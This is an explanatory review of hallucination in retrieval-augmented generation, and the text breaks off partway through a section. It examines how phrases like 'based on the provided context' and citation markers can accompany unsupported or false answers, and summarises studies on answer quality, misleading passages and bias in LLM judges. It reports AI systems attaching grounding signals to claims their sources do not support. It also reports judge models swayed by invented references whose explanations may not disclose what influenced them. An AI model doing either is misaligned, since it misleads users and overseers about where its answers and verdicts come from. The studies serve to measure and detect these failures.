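# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation: why attribution phrases can hide factually wrong answers

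## What does "based on the provided context" claim?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a large language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Law firms, companies and search services use RAG because a language model on its own answers from its training, which may be thin, wrong or out of date. The answers often open with words such as "based on the provided context" or cite a document at the end of a sentence. The model generates these attributions along with the rest of the answer, and it can attach them to statements the documents do not support. Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported *hallucination*, though they disagree about whether to measure it against the documents or against the world.

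### How a RAG system produces an answer

Before anyone asks a question, engineers cut the documents into short chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the nearest chunks in its database and adds them to the prompt. These chunks are the *context*. In *MetaRAG*, Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025) ran such a system on 23 internal company documents, using chunks of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and adding the three nearest chunks to each question.

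The survey *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain as a series of functions. The system may rewrite the query q into a clearer one, q′ = T(q). The retriever returns a set of references R′, and a filter keeps the most relevant of them, R_final = V(R′). A template combines the question and references into the prompt, P = S(q′, R_final), from which the model generates its response. Some systems add a correction step that revises the draft using the question and the references. Without that step, no component compares the finished answer with the references.

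Retrieval can help a model get facts right. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. A "closed-book" model has only its training to draw on, and for a more obscure case it may give a realistic-looking but wrong year. An "open-book" model has the case record in its prompt and can copy the date.

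However, a model given retrieved documents still draws on its *parametric memory*, which is what it learned in training, and it can follow that memory when the two conflict. Magesh and colleagues point to legal exceptions. A model may have seen far more text about the general rule than about the special case in the retrieved document, and so may follow the general rule. In a deliberately absurd example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) describes answers that depart from the supplied context as a significant remaining challenge for RAG systems.

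An answer can also combine the provided context and the model's memory in one sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows a summary that an early GPT model wrote of a BBC article on the London mayoral race. The article did not give the year of the election. The model correctly added "2016", but in the same sentence it replaced the candidate Zac Goldsmith with a non-existent "Zac Goldwin". The wording doesn't show which parts came from the article, which from memory and which from neither.

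### Attribution phrases, citation markers and quotations

An *attribution phrase*, such as "according to the documents", credits an answer to the context as a whole. It doesn't identify a specific passage, so a reader who wants to check the answer has to search everything the system retrieved. It's also unclear where the attribution ends, because a phrase at the start of a paragraph seems to cover every sentence after it.

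A *citation marker*, typically a bracketed number or a link, ties a sentence to one passage so the reader knows where to look. It can still go wrong in more than one way. The grading instructions of *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination in long conversations, distinguish "reference grounding", which requires that the cited source exist and match its citation details, from "content grounding", which requires that the source fully support what the answer attributes to it. Much of the confusion in advertising comes from treating these as the same thing. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case written by another judge, so the promise held only in the sense that the link led to a real document.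 They suspect the tool chose this case because its text resembled the query, since the order is about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times and has a plaintiff named William Luther.

A *quotation* reproduces the words of a passage, so a computer can check it by searching for the string. But a genuine quotation can appear next to a claim it does not support.

### Four answers about a pump

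Suppose the context is this passage: "The Model K pump carries a warranty of two years on parts. Labour is covered for twelve months." A user asks how long labour is covered. Each of the following answers begins with "Based on the provided context".

- Answer A: labour is covered for twelve months.
- Answer B: labour is covered for two years.
- Answer C: labour is covered for twelve months, and the pump ships free. The free shipping is real, but the passage does not mention it.
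- Answer D: labour is covered for twelve months. The wording is the same as in A, but the maker has meanwhile cut the cover to six months and nobody has updated the passage.

Answer B could even quote the passage accurately ("a warranty of two years on parts") and remain wrong about labour.

Checking whether the passage *supports* a claim means comparing two texts. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test in which a claim s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The claim has to be complete before anyone can apply the test. In one of the paper's examples, a system answers a question about George Harrison with "he was 25 years old", which the annotator must expand to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage with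 his date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim, even though the reader has to work out his age. Likewise, "twelve months" has to be expanded to a statement about labour on the Model K, which then passes. The same statement with "two years" fails, because the passage attaches that term to parts. The test relies on *entailment*, in which one text, if true, makes another true.

Whether a claim is *factually correct* depends on the pump and its maker, not on what the passage says. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factual correctness from their framework. They take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate evaluation, so answer D passes their test.

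A separate question is *reliance*, or whether the model used the passage to arrive at the claim. A model trained on many pump warranties might have learned to answer "twelve months" and produce answer A word for word without using the passage. The claim would still be supported and correct. Conversely, the model behind answer B may well have used the passage and misread it, since "two years" appears there. Determining whether the model relied on the passage requires experiments on the model, because the answer alone doesn't show it.

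Taken literally, "based on the provided context" means that the answer was drawn from the passages. This implies that the passages support the answer and that the answer relies on them, but not that the passages are true. In D, the phrase may therefore be accurate even though the answer is false. In B, the answer misreports the passage it is supposedly based on. In C, the phrase fits the claim about labour but not the one about shipping, so each claim has to be checked separately. Sorting the claims by support and factual correctness gives four cells.

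| | Factually correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports it | A: twelve months' labour cover | D: twelve months' labour cover, after the maker cut it to six |
| The passage does not support it | C: the added claim that the pump ships free | B: two years' labour cover |

Reliance has no place in the table, because two models could produce the same sentence by different routes.

### Stealthy hallucination

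A *stealthy hallucination* is a false or unsupported claim presented with the outward signs of grounding. In the pump example, B, D and the shipping claim in C are stealthy hallucinations. The name is only a description, as researchers have not settled on a technical term.

The existing term closest to "stealthy hallucination" is "misgrounded", from Magesh and colleagues. Their example is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about something else. They count the misgrounded version as a hallucination even though the statement is true. If the statement has no citation, they call it "ungrounded" and mark it only as incomplete, because an uncited statement makes no false claim about a source. For the same reason, the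 definition of a stealthy hallucination includes the outward sign. Without its opening phrase, answer C would merely contain an extra fact. Their term is narrower in one respect, because they apply it only to otherwise correct answers and class false answers as hallucinated whatever they cite.

Counting D as a hallucination is open to dispute. *HalluLens* would not, because it measures output against what the model had available, in training or in its input, and puts answers that have become outdated under "factuality". That distinction is practical, since fixing D takes a newer document and fixing B takes a model that reads documents more accurately. But it leaves out how hard the error is for a user to detect. Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to a later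 case that described *Casey* and had not itself been overturned. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, since a user can find them only by opening the source, reading it and judging its authority. A customer who receives answer D has much the same problem. Giving D its own cell shows that it needs a different fix from B without treating the answer as correct.

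Researchers have disagreed for longer about claims like the free shipping in C. Maynez and colleagues had annotators assess the summaries that several systems wrote for 500 news articles. More than 70 per cent of the one-sentence summaries contained something the article did not support, and where the systems had added outside information, over 90 per cent of the additions were wrong. They still argued for tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary. Those systems are obsolete, so the percentages are of little use for judging current models, but the argument still applies. It does not cover answer C, though, because including background knowledge in a summary does not imply that the knowledge came from the article.

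*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) attributes disputes of this kind to researchers not stating which source they check answers against. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model given that passage and asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has none. A researcher in summarisation may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question answering may accept it as true. The paper proposes that every evaluation state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

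In the pump example, the method's verdicts depend on the reference. If the passage is the sole authority, B is false, D is true and the shipping claim in C is "unknown", which Liu and colleagues do not automatically count as hallucination. If the maker's current terms are the authority, B and D are false and the shipping claim is true. So C passes with either reference, even though its opening phrase attributes to the passage a claim that the passage does not contain. To catch this error, an evaluator would have to treat "the context states that the pump ships free" as a separate claim.

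### Why "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not help

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" ones. Most papers take these terms from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), where an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A remark in the summary about Chinese vaccine trials that the article never mentions is extrinsic, and may be true. By these definitions, B is intrinsic and the shipping claim in C is extrinsic. *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations in RAG, uses the same definitions.

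The definitions hold steady only while everyone agrees on what the source is. In summarisation it is the article. For question answering, Ji and colleagues already noted that researchers mostly took world knowledge as the source. Once models began to answer with no document at all, the meanings drifted apart:

- Bang and colleagues tie "extrinsic" to inconsistency with the training data and "intrinsic" to inconsistency with the input, including content that the input does not support. Ziwei Ji, first author of the 2022 survey, is one of the authors of this revision. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it.
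- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, use "extrinsic" for flawed internal knowledge and "intrinsic" for unfaithfulness to the context.
- Sok and colleagues have it the other way round. For them "intrinsic" concerns the model's internal knowledge and "extrinsic" concerns conflict with the retrieved documents, a division they credit to Ji and colleagues.
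- *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, places unfaithfulness to the training data under "intrinsic", together with unfaithfulness to the input.
- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, require of an extrinsic hallucination that external knowledge bases cannot verify it either. They then propose replacing the pair with "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination.

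Answer B is thus an intrinsic hallucination for Ji and colleagues and an extrinsic one for Sok and colleagues. This difference can reverse the meaning of a finding. Sok and colleagues write that RAG works against intrinsic hallucinations but remains prone to extrinsic ones, meaning that retrieval fills gaps in the model's knowledge but the model may still ignore or misread the documents. A reader using Ji and colleagues' 2022 definitions would conclude that RAG prevents answers that contradict the documents, such as answer B. All four pump answers can be described by whether they are supported and whether they are factually correct, without the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

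## How do false answers come to carry attribution phrases, and how often?

A language model writes its answer from left to right, so if it opens with "based on the provided context", it writes that phrase before any of the claims the phrase is supposed to cover. The wording also tends to follow the model's instructions, which stay the same from one question to the next. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected almost 18,000 answers from six language models. For the question-answering part, each model was instructed to keep strictly to three retrieved passages and to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" if these did not contain the answer. One of the answers begins "Based on the given passages" and then misreports one of the passages.

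A false answer can come to open with an attribution phrase in several ways. The retriever may find nothing useful, so the model answers from memory. The model may misread or overstate a good passage, or join facts that do not belong together. It may also accurately repeat a passage that is itself wrong. The main studies of these errors count unsupported or false answers without recording how the answers opened, so their figures show how many errors attribution phrases could hide, but not how often they do so.

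### Answers from memory

A retriever that ranks chunks by similarity returns the nearest ones even when none contains the answer. The prompt for an unanswerable question therefore looks much like any other, with an instruction, a question and several passages on roughly the right subject. If the model answers from its parametric memory, it can still attribute the answer to the context, and a citation marker will still lead to a real document.

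In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) measured how often commercial products do this. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a public test set, and collected one web page for each. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 lacked the answer. They kept these 18 questions as "canaries", questions whose answers are absent from the knowledge base. A system that answers only from its documents should decline all of them, so any answer counts as a violation, even a true one. In August 2026 they ran every question three times on each of three products loaded with the same 1,000 pages, which gave 54 canary trials per product.

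| Product | Underlying model | Canary trials answered | Factually correct among those | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 96.8% |
| OpenAI RAG | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 86.6% |

The 54 tests are not independent, because they are 18 questions asked three times each, but the gap between the Gemini system and the other two is too wide for that to matter. The gap between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai comes from one question in 18, which is too little to rank them.

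The Gemini system almost never declined to answer, even though the researchers had sent both it and the OpenAI system a message telling them to answer from the knowledge base and giving them wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, even though it never received this instruction, because its platform does not accept such a message with each request. The researchers discovered this from their logs after the test.

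The researchers attribute the difference to what each product does when retrieval is weak. On questions other than the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. Google's search attached passages to almost every request, and the Gemini system answered almost every question. It must therefore have had retrieved passages for nearly all the canaries it answered, though none of those passages contained the answer. A user who saw the list of sources would have had no sign that the answer was missing from them.

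All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which is a reason for caution, although they released their logs and their own product came last of the three on their main score. They also ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and they used Google's lighter "Flash" model because their quota for the larger "Pro" model was too small. By October 2026, none of the three models was the strongest its maker offered. The result shows that a current product can give an answer to almost every question its documents don't answer, but Google's larger models may behave differently.

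### Why accuracy scores miss this

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives a point when an answer matches the known correct one and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. On a canary question, a correct answer from memory therefore earns the same point as one read from a document. A wrong guess scores the same as a refusal, so always answering can raise a system's score but never lower it.

The Gemini system had the highest accuracy, and part of its lead came from answering without support, which it did more often than any other product. Its 33 correct canary answers added 1.1 percentage points to its accuracy over 3,000 trials, and its 20 wrong ones did not lower it. Without credit for canaries, its lead over the OpenAI system would shrink from 2.0 points to 1.1.

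Do Rosario and colleagues use a different score, in which a wrong answer costs four points and a refusal costs nothing:

Q = Pr(correct) − 4 × Pr(wrong)

A system with probability p of being right scores p − 4(1 − p) points on average when it answers. That is positive only when p is above 0.8, so below that level the system does better to decline. The penalty alone would still reward a lucky correct answer from memory, so the researchers count every canary answer as wrong, even if it is true. This moves the Gemini system from first place to second, behind OpenAI's, and with a penalty of nine points it falls to third. Repeating the exercise requires knowing which answers the documents lack, which isn't needed to calculate an accuracy score.

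A model's memory is also most likely to be right about public facts, whereas it has had no chance to learn the terms of an unpublished contract. The researchers expect that a system that never declines to answer would invent answers about private documents, but they did not test any. Even on public facts, GPT-5.4 with no documents was right in only 34.0 per cent of the answers it attempted, against 98.0 per cent for OpenAI's product with the documents available. Retrieval removed most of the errors, and the canary test examines the cases where it could not help.

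### Misread and overstated passages

A model can also make errors when it has the right passage. Niu and colleagues gave their six models 2,965 tasks of three kinds: answering everyday questions from three passages, describing a local business from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising news articles. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked every stretch of text that the source did not support and sorted the errors into four types.

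| Type | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict: the answer plainly contradicts the source | About 500 injured people had gone to Kathmandu, most of them by road | A team "airlifted" 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict: a changed word alters the meaning | The law bars trademarks that are "disparaging" | The law bars trademarks that are "disqualified" |
| Evident baseless information: the answer adds a detail with no support | A restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
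| Subtle baseless information: the answer adds something inferred or assumed | A customer praises a bar's happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

The boundary between "evident" and "subtle" isn't sharp. An invented timetable for a happy hour seems no subtler than an invented delivery service.

The answer that begins "Based on the given passages" is about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. According to the passage, 3D ultrasounds are best done between weeks 20 and 32, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators marked this as an evident conflict, but it would be easy to overlook, because a reader who searches the passage for "20 and 32 weeks" will find those numbers. The model probably drew on the passage, so the attribution phrase is partly accurate, which makes the mistake harder to suspect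 than if the answer were on the wrong subject.

Overall, 43.1 per cent of the answers contained at least one marked error. For question answering the figure was 29.1 per cent, but models differed widely. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 made errors in 48 of 989 answers, and the smallest Llama 2 model in 510. All six models date from 2023 and newer ones have long replaced them, so these rates are a poor guide to systems in use now. In question answering and news summaries, errors were much more likely to occur towards the end of an answer, well away from an opening attribution phrase that seems to cover the whole text.

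These rates measure unsupported text, some of which is true. The annotators separately labelled errors that might be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the article didn't name. This label covers 13.5 per cent of all marked errors and 29 per cent of those in question answering. The other errors aren't all false either, since the annotators compared answers with sources and didn't investigate the facts.

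The original annotators also missed a great deal. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-examined 2,675 RAGTruth answers. They had a language model audit the existing labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases in which its verdict differed. The labels changed in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, a quarter of all the answers examined, the original annotators had found no error and the new review found at least one. The researchers sorted the 3,540 added errors by pattern:

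- *Unsupported generalisation* made up 38.62 per cent. In one article, Turkey was the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The answer described it as a "common route" for people joining a terrorist group, which is a claim about how many people use it.
- *Numeric or logical inconsistency* made up 25.42 per cent.
- *Inference stated as fact* made up 17.54 per cent. One source discussed whether a university fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and noted that it would have to establish damages. In the answer, the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm".
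- *Interference from prior knowledge* made up 8.08 per cent. A source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe" and the model wrote "John Doe", presumably because it is the usual placeholder name.
- The remaining 10.34 per cent fitted none of these patterns.

An example of numeric inconsistency shows why trained annotators miss such errors. An article reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers and both groups appear in the article, and the sentence sounds like an ordinary summary. A reader has to add up the figures to see that the model gave the total as the number of passengers, which makes five people too many.

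The new labels are themselves open to question. The reviewers looked only at cases that the language model had disputed, apart from a spot check of 70 undisputed ones, in which they found over 98 per cent correct. They report that the model flagged 1,546 cases and that the same number ended up different, which suggests that they seldom or never sided fully with the original annotators. They also used the new labels to score an error detector they were developing. But Yu and colleagues point to a separate re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers, in which two annotators worked independently and the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. The exact count depends on how strict the reader is, but both reviews found that the original labels had missed many errors.

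### Facts joined in the wrong way

Some errors use only material from the source but connect it wrongly, as in answer B about the pump. RAGTruth contains a more elaborate case. According to the source, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman had no contact with the surviving band members until they met at the 2006 premiere of *The Beatles Love*. The model wrote that the couple divorced in 1968 "but later reconciled and attended" the premiere. The couple appear to be John and Cynthia Lennon, and John died in 1980.

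The divorce, the premiere and both dates come from the source, and only the reconciliation is invented. Here the facts came from a single article, but a RAG system puts several passages in one prompt, so the two halves of such a sentence can come from unrelated documents. The attribution phrase raises no suspicion because it credits the context as a whole, which does contain both halves. Citation markers help only a careful reader, because each would lead to a document that confirms part of the sentence, and the reader would have to notice that neither document confirms the connection.

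A question can lead a model into this kind of error. In an example from Ming and colleagues, the user asks whether carpooling or public transport had more commuters in Dallas in 2009. The context gives the shares for carpooling and public transport in 2015, but its only figure for 2009 is the share of people who drove to work alone. The correct response is that the context does not answer the question. A model that answers "carpooling" has applied the 2015 figures to 2009. The benchmark includes about 2,400 questions whose contexts lack the answer. The researchers created these contexts by having a language model rewrite passages to remove the evidence while keeping related details.

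Many good answers depend on combining facts. Yu and colleagues describe a company policy in which one sentence limits a promotional extension to free trials, another restricts it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets its length at seven days. The claim that verified new users can extend the free trial by seven days follows only from the three sentences together. An unsound combination can read as smoothly as a sound one.

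How often models make wrong connections is unclear. Neither RAGTruth nor its re-annotation has a category for them, and Niu and colleagues classify the Beatles example as baseless information. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, offer some indirect evidence about the role of retrieval. They tested 12 combinations of retriever, reranker (which orders the retrieved documents by relevance) and language model on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer agreed with the expert's reply to the same question.

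Answers tended to be better with better reranking but worse with retrievers that found more of the relevant statutes. The language model received 20 documents in every combination, so longer prompts cannot explain this. A wider search may have brought in more provisions that looked relevant but did not apply, which the model could then have mixed into its answer. This is only one possible explanation for a correlation, and the study did not separate misreadings from wrong connections. GPT-4o judged the answers and was also one of the two models that wrote them. Kim and Lee tried to limit its bias by comparing each answer with an expert reply and running every comparison in both orders.

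### False and outdated passages

In the last route, which led to answer D about the pump, the model correctly reports a passage that is wrong.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether models notice a false answer in a passage they are given. He took questions from two public collections, found a Wikipedia passage containing the correct answer to each and replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one. In one passage, "Ram Nath Kovind took office as the 14th President of India" became "Jaime Jarrín took office". He put the edited passage in the prompt with four others that did not contain the answer. For comparison, he also gave the models the same questions with five passages that all lacked the answer. The method produced usable edits for 532 questions, which he tested on three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

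He mainly wanted to know whether a suitable prompt could make the models decline to answer. All the prompts told the model to use only the provided context. The simplest gave no guidance on declining. Another told the model to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, and another asked it to reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient before deciding. Two more elaborate methods added a second run in which the model answered from memory alone. One abstained if the two answers disagreed. The other used a separate entailment model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. Both accepted the answer from the context if the model had no confident answer from memory.

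| Method | Answered with the misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on declining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the explicit rule to abstain, the models answered at most 1 per cent of the questions when the evidence was missing, but between 13.6 and 74.3 per cent, depending on the model and the collection, when the edited passage was present. This makes sense because the rule applies only when the context lacks enough information to answer, and the edited passage contains enough, even though the information is wrong.

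Memory was a poor check because, without documents, the models correctly answered only 12.0 per cent of the questions used in the misleading condition. A method that abstains whenever memory and context disagree therefore rejects many correct answers from the context. When the passages were correct, the comparison method declined to answer half of the questions that the same models had answered correctly under the simple rule. The entailment check kept more of these correct answers, but it failed when the model's memory contained the same wrong answer as the edited passage.

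The three models had 7,980 opportunities to answer a question with a misleading passage (532 questions under each of five methods). They declined about 70 per cent of the time and gave 2,350 answers. Of these answers, 59.6 per cent repeated the planted name, date or number, 4.3 per cent were correct despite the passage, and 36.2 per cent were wrong in some other way.

The models in these tests had to answer in fixed data fields, which left no room for an introductory phrase. If a model had added "based on the provided context" to a planted answer, the phrase would have been true. Setiawan tested compressed versions of small models, not frontier systems. He also audited 200 of the edits and judged 13 per cent incoherent, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery as the Republic of Indonesia's opponent. When he left out the incoherent edits, the models answered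 slightly more often.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, but the counterfactual part of FaithEval, a benchmark by Ming and colleagues, counts much the same behaviour as a success. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions from a school-level test and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option. In one example, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the context describes overlooked magnetic properties of wood. The options include the true explanation, that wood is buoyant, but the benchmark accepts only "wood is magnetic". Ming and colleagues instruct the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the false answer is correct under their instructions.

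The two tests give priority to different sources, and Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state which source it prioritises. A user cannot tell from the phrase "based on the provided context" which one the system's designers chose. A model given one false passage and no contrary evidence could probably recognise it as false only by relying on the kind of memory that retrieval is supposed to replace.

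The model has more information to work with when the documents disagree. Another part of FaithEval tests this with about 1,500 questions, and the model is told to reply "conflict". In one question, one document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and another calls it William Shakespeare. Setiawan cites an earlier finding that roughly a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released up to September 2024 and combined their scores on missing, conflicting and counterfactual contexts. The best model from each of seven developers scored between 30.3 and 76.8 out of 100, and larger models weren't reliably better.

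Passages also become false without anybody editing them. The question behind Setiawan's example was "Who is the president of India in present time?", and the answer key still lists Ram Nath Kovind, who left office in July 2022. A model that repeats the unedited Wikipedia sentence is scored correct for an answer that is no longer true.

### Wrong answers with sources in commercial products

The product test by Do Rosario and colleagues also shows how often wrong answers come with sources when the documents contain the answer. Over 3,000 trials, excluding canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers and the Gemini system gave 70. CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources in 98 per cent of its wrong answers, and all of the Gemini system's wrong answers had retrieved passages attached. OpenAI's interface does not provide comparable data.

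Wrong answers were therefore rare, at a little over 2 per cent, but the presence of a source barely helped to identify them. It could not help at all for the Gemini system, which returned passages with both right and wrong answers. The researchers recorded only that the products had returned sources, not whether each source supported the answer. Some errors may be misreadings of a relevant page, and others may rest on a page about something else.

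Legal research tools have a much worse record, though on harder questions. According to Kim and Lee, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in one in six answers even from tools sold as "hallucination-free". That figure includes misgrounded answers, which send lawyers to the wrong case, as well as untrue ones, so it is not a rate of false answers. The contrast with the 2 per cent above also doesn't show that products improved between 2024 and 2026, because the questions were different. Do Rosario and colleagues asked for single facts and had collected a page for each one, whereas a legal question may require the tool to find several authorities, work out which still apply and reason from them.

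## Do citations sway the people and models that grade answers?

Of the wrong answers whose sources Do Rosario and colleagues could examine in their product test, nearly all cited at least one. The harm depends partly on whether a citation makes an answer look better to someone who has not opened the cited source. The same question applies to *LLM judges*, the language models that researchers and companies use to grade other models' answers. A judge that rewards the appearance of grounding will overrate answers that their sources don't support.

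### Readers' votes

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes for *Search Arena* from the 11,650 users of a public website between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Users typed in their own questions, read answers from two unnamed systems with web search and could vote for the one they preferred. Only 19.3 per cent of the questions asked for a simple fact. Many of the others asked for an analysis or a recommendation and had no single right answer, so the votes measure preference rather than accuracy. When three experts judged a sample of 100 pairs, they agreed with the voter 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

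To find out which features of an answer went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength s and predicts votes from the difference in strength. They added a term for the difference d between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, measured on a normalised scale. In its usual form, the model is:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + βd)))

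The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with votes after accounting for the strength of the two systems. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win, and a β of zero means that the feature doesn't help predict the vote. For the number of citations, β was 0.209.

The researchers then examined whether the quality of the citations mattered. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of question and collected more than 20,000 web pages for them. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit advantage in either kind raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to about 57 per cent. Because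 of the normalisation, a unit is not a fixed number of citations. The coefficient for contradicting citations did not differ significantly from zero.

When the researchers inspected the citations labelled "irrelevant", they found loosely related sources, invented connections and claims that departed subtly from the page, as well as links to pages on other subjects. Many of these citations would have looked reasonable until someone compared the page with the claim. The researchers do not mention recording whether voters opened any links, so the similar coefficients could mean that voters did not check or that they checked and did not mind. Voters did respond to the kind of site cited, slightly disfavoring answers that cited Wikipedia and slightly favoring those that cited blogs, forums or social media.

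These results are associations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Nobody showed the same answer with citations to some people and without them to others. Longer answers also won more votes, with a coefficient of 0.334, and they have room for more claims and more citations. An answer with many citations may also cover more of what the user wanted to know. The result for contradicting citations is even weaker, because a non-significant coefficient could mean that readers overlook contradictions or that the sample contained too few of them to measure an effect.

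In one experiment, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, and switched off inline citations so that they would not bias the votes. The version with search won 143 times and the version without it won 156 times, with 245 ties, which is not a significant difference. On the search site, a model without search lost to search systems by 126 votes to 90. The opponents and questions were different there, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of citations.

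Such preferences can also affect how later models write, because developers use them in training. In their conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues name Olmo 3, an open model, as an example of their data being used this way.

### Adding an invented reference

Experiments can isolate the effect of a citation on an LLM judge. The researcher asks the judge to choose between two answers, then adds an invented reference to one of them and asks again. The answers are otherwise unchanged, so if the judge changes its verdict more often than it does when shown the original pair twice, the reference is the likely cause. Researchers call this effect of references on verdicts *authority bias*.

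Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran the test on six judge models using 150 pairs of answers. Newer models have since replaced all six. In one example, two assistants correctly calculate the dot product of two vectors. The altered version of the second answer ends with a reference to page 45 of *Understanding Basic Arithmetic* by J. Smith, a book made up for the experiment.

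| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after adding the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |

With citations added, ChatGPT changed its verdict in about a third of the pairs, compared with less than a tenth when it simply judged the same pairs again. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict about as often with citations as on a plain repeat, but its repeat rate was already the highest of any judge.

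The figures show how often verdicts changed, but not which answer gained. In the cases that Ye and colleagues describe, the judge openly favoured the answer with the citation. However, a judge that recognised that the book was invented could reasonably mark the answer down, and that would count as bias too. Web addresses changed fewer verdicts than quotations or books did.

None of these judges had a document to check the reference against. A judge in a RAG evaluation usually has the retrieved passages in its prompt and could check citations against them, so the effect may be smaller there. The experiment more closely matches comparisons in which the judge sees only the question and the two answers.

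### Influences that judges do not mention

If judges always gave citations as a reason, as in Ye and colleagues' examples, a developer could find the bias by reading their explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' explanations reveal what influenced them. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, with a made-up label after each text. For example, the labels might date the first answer to 1950 and the second to 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts and asked again. They also recorded whether the judge mentioned the label in its explanation.

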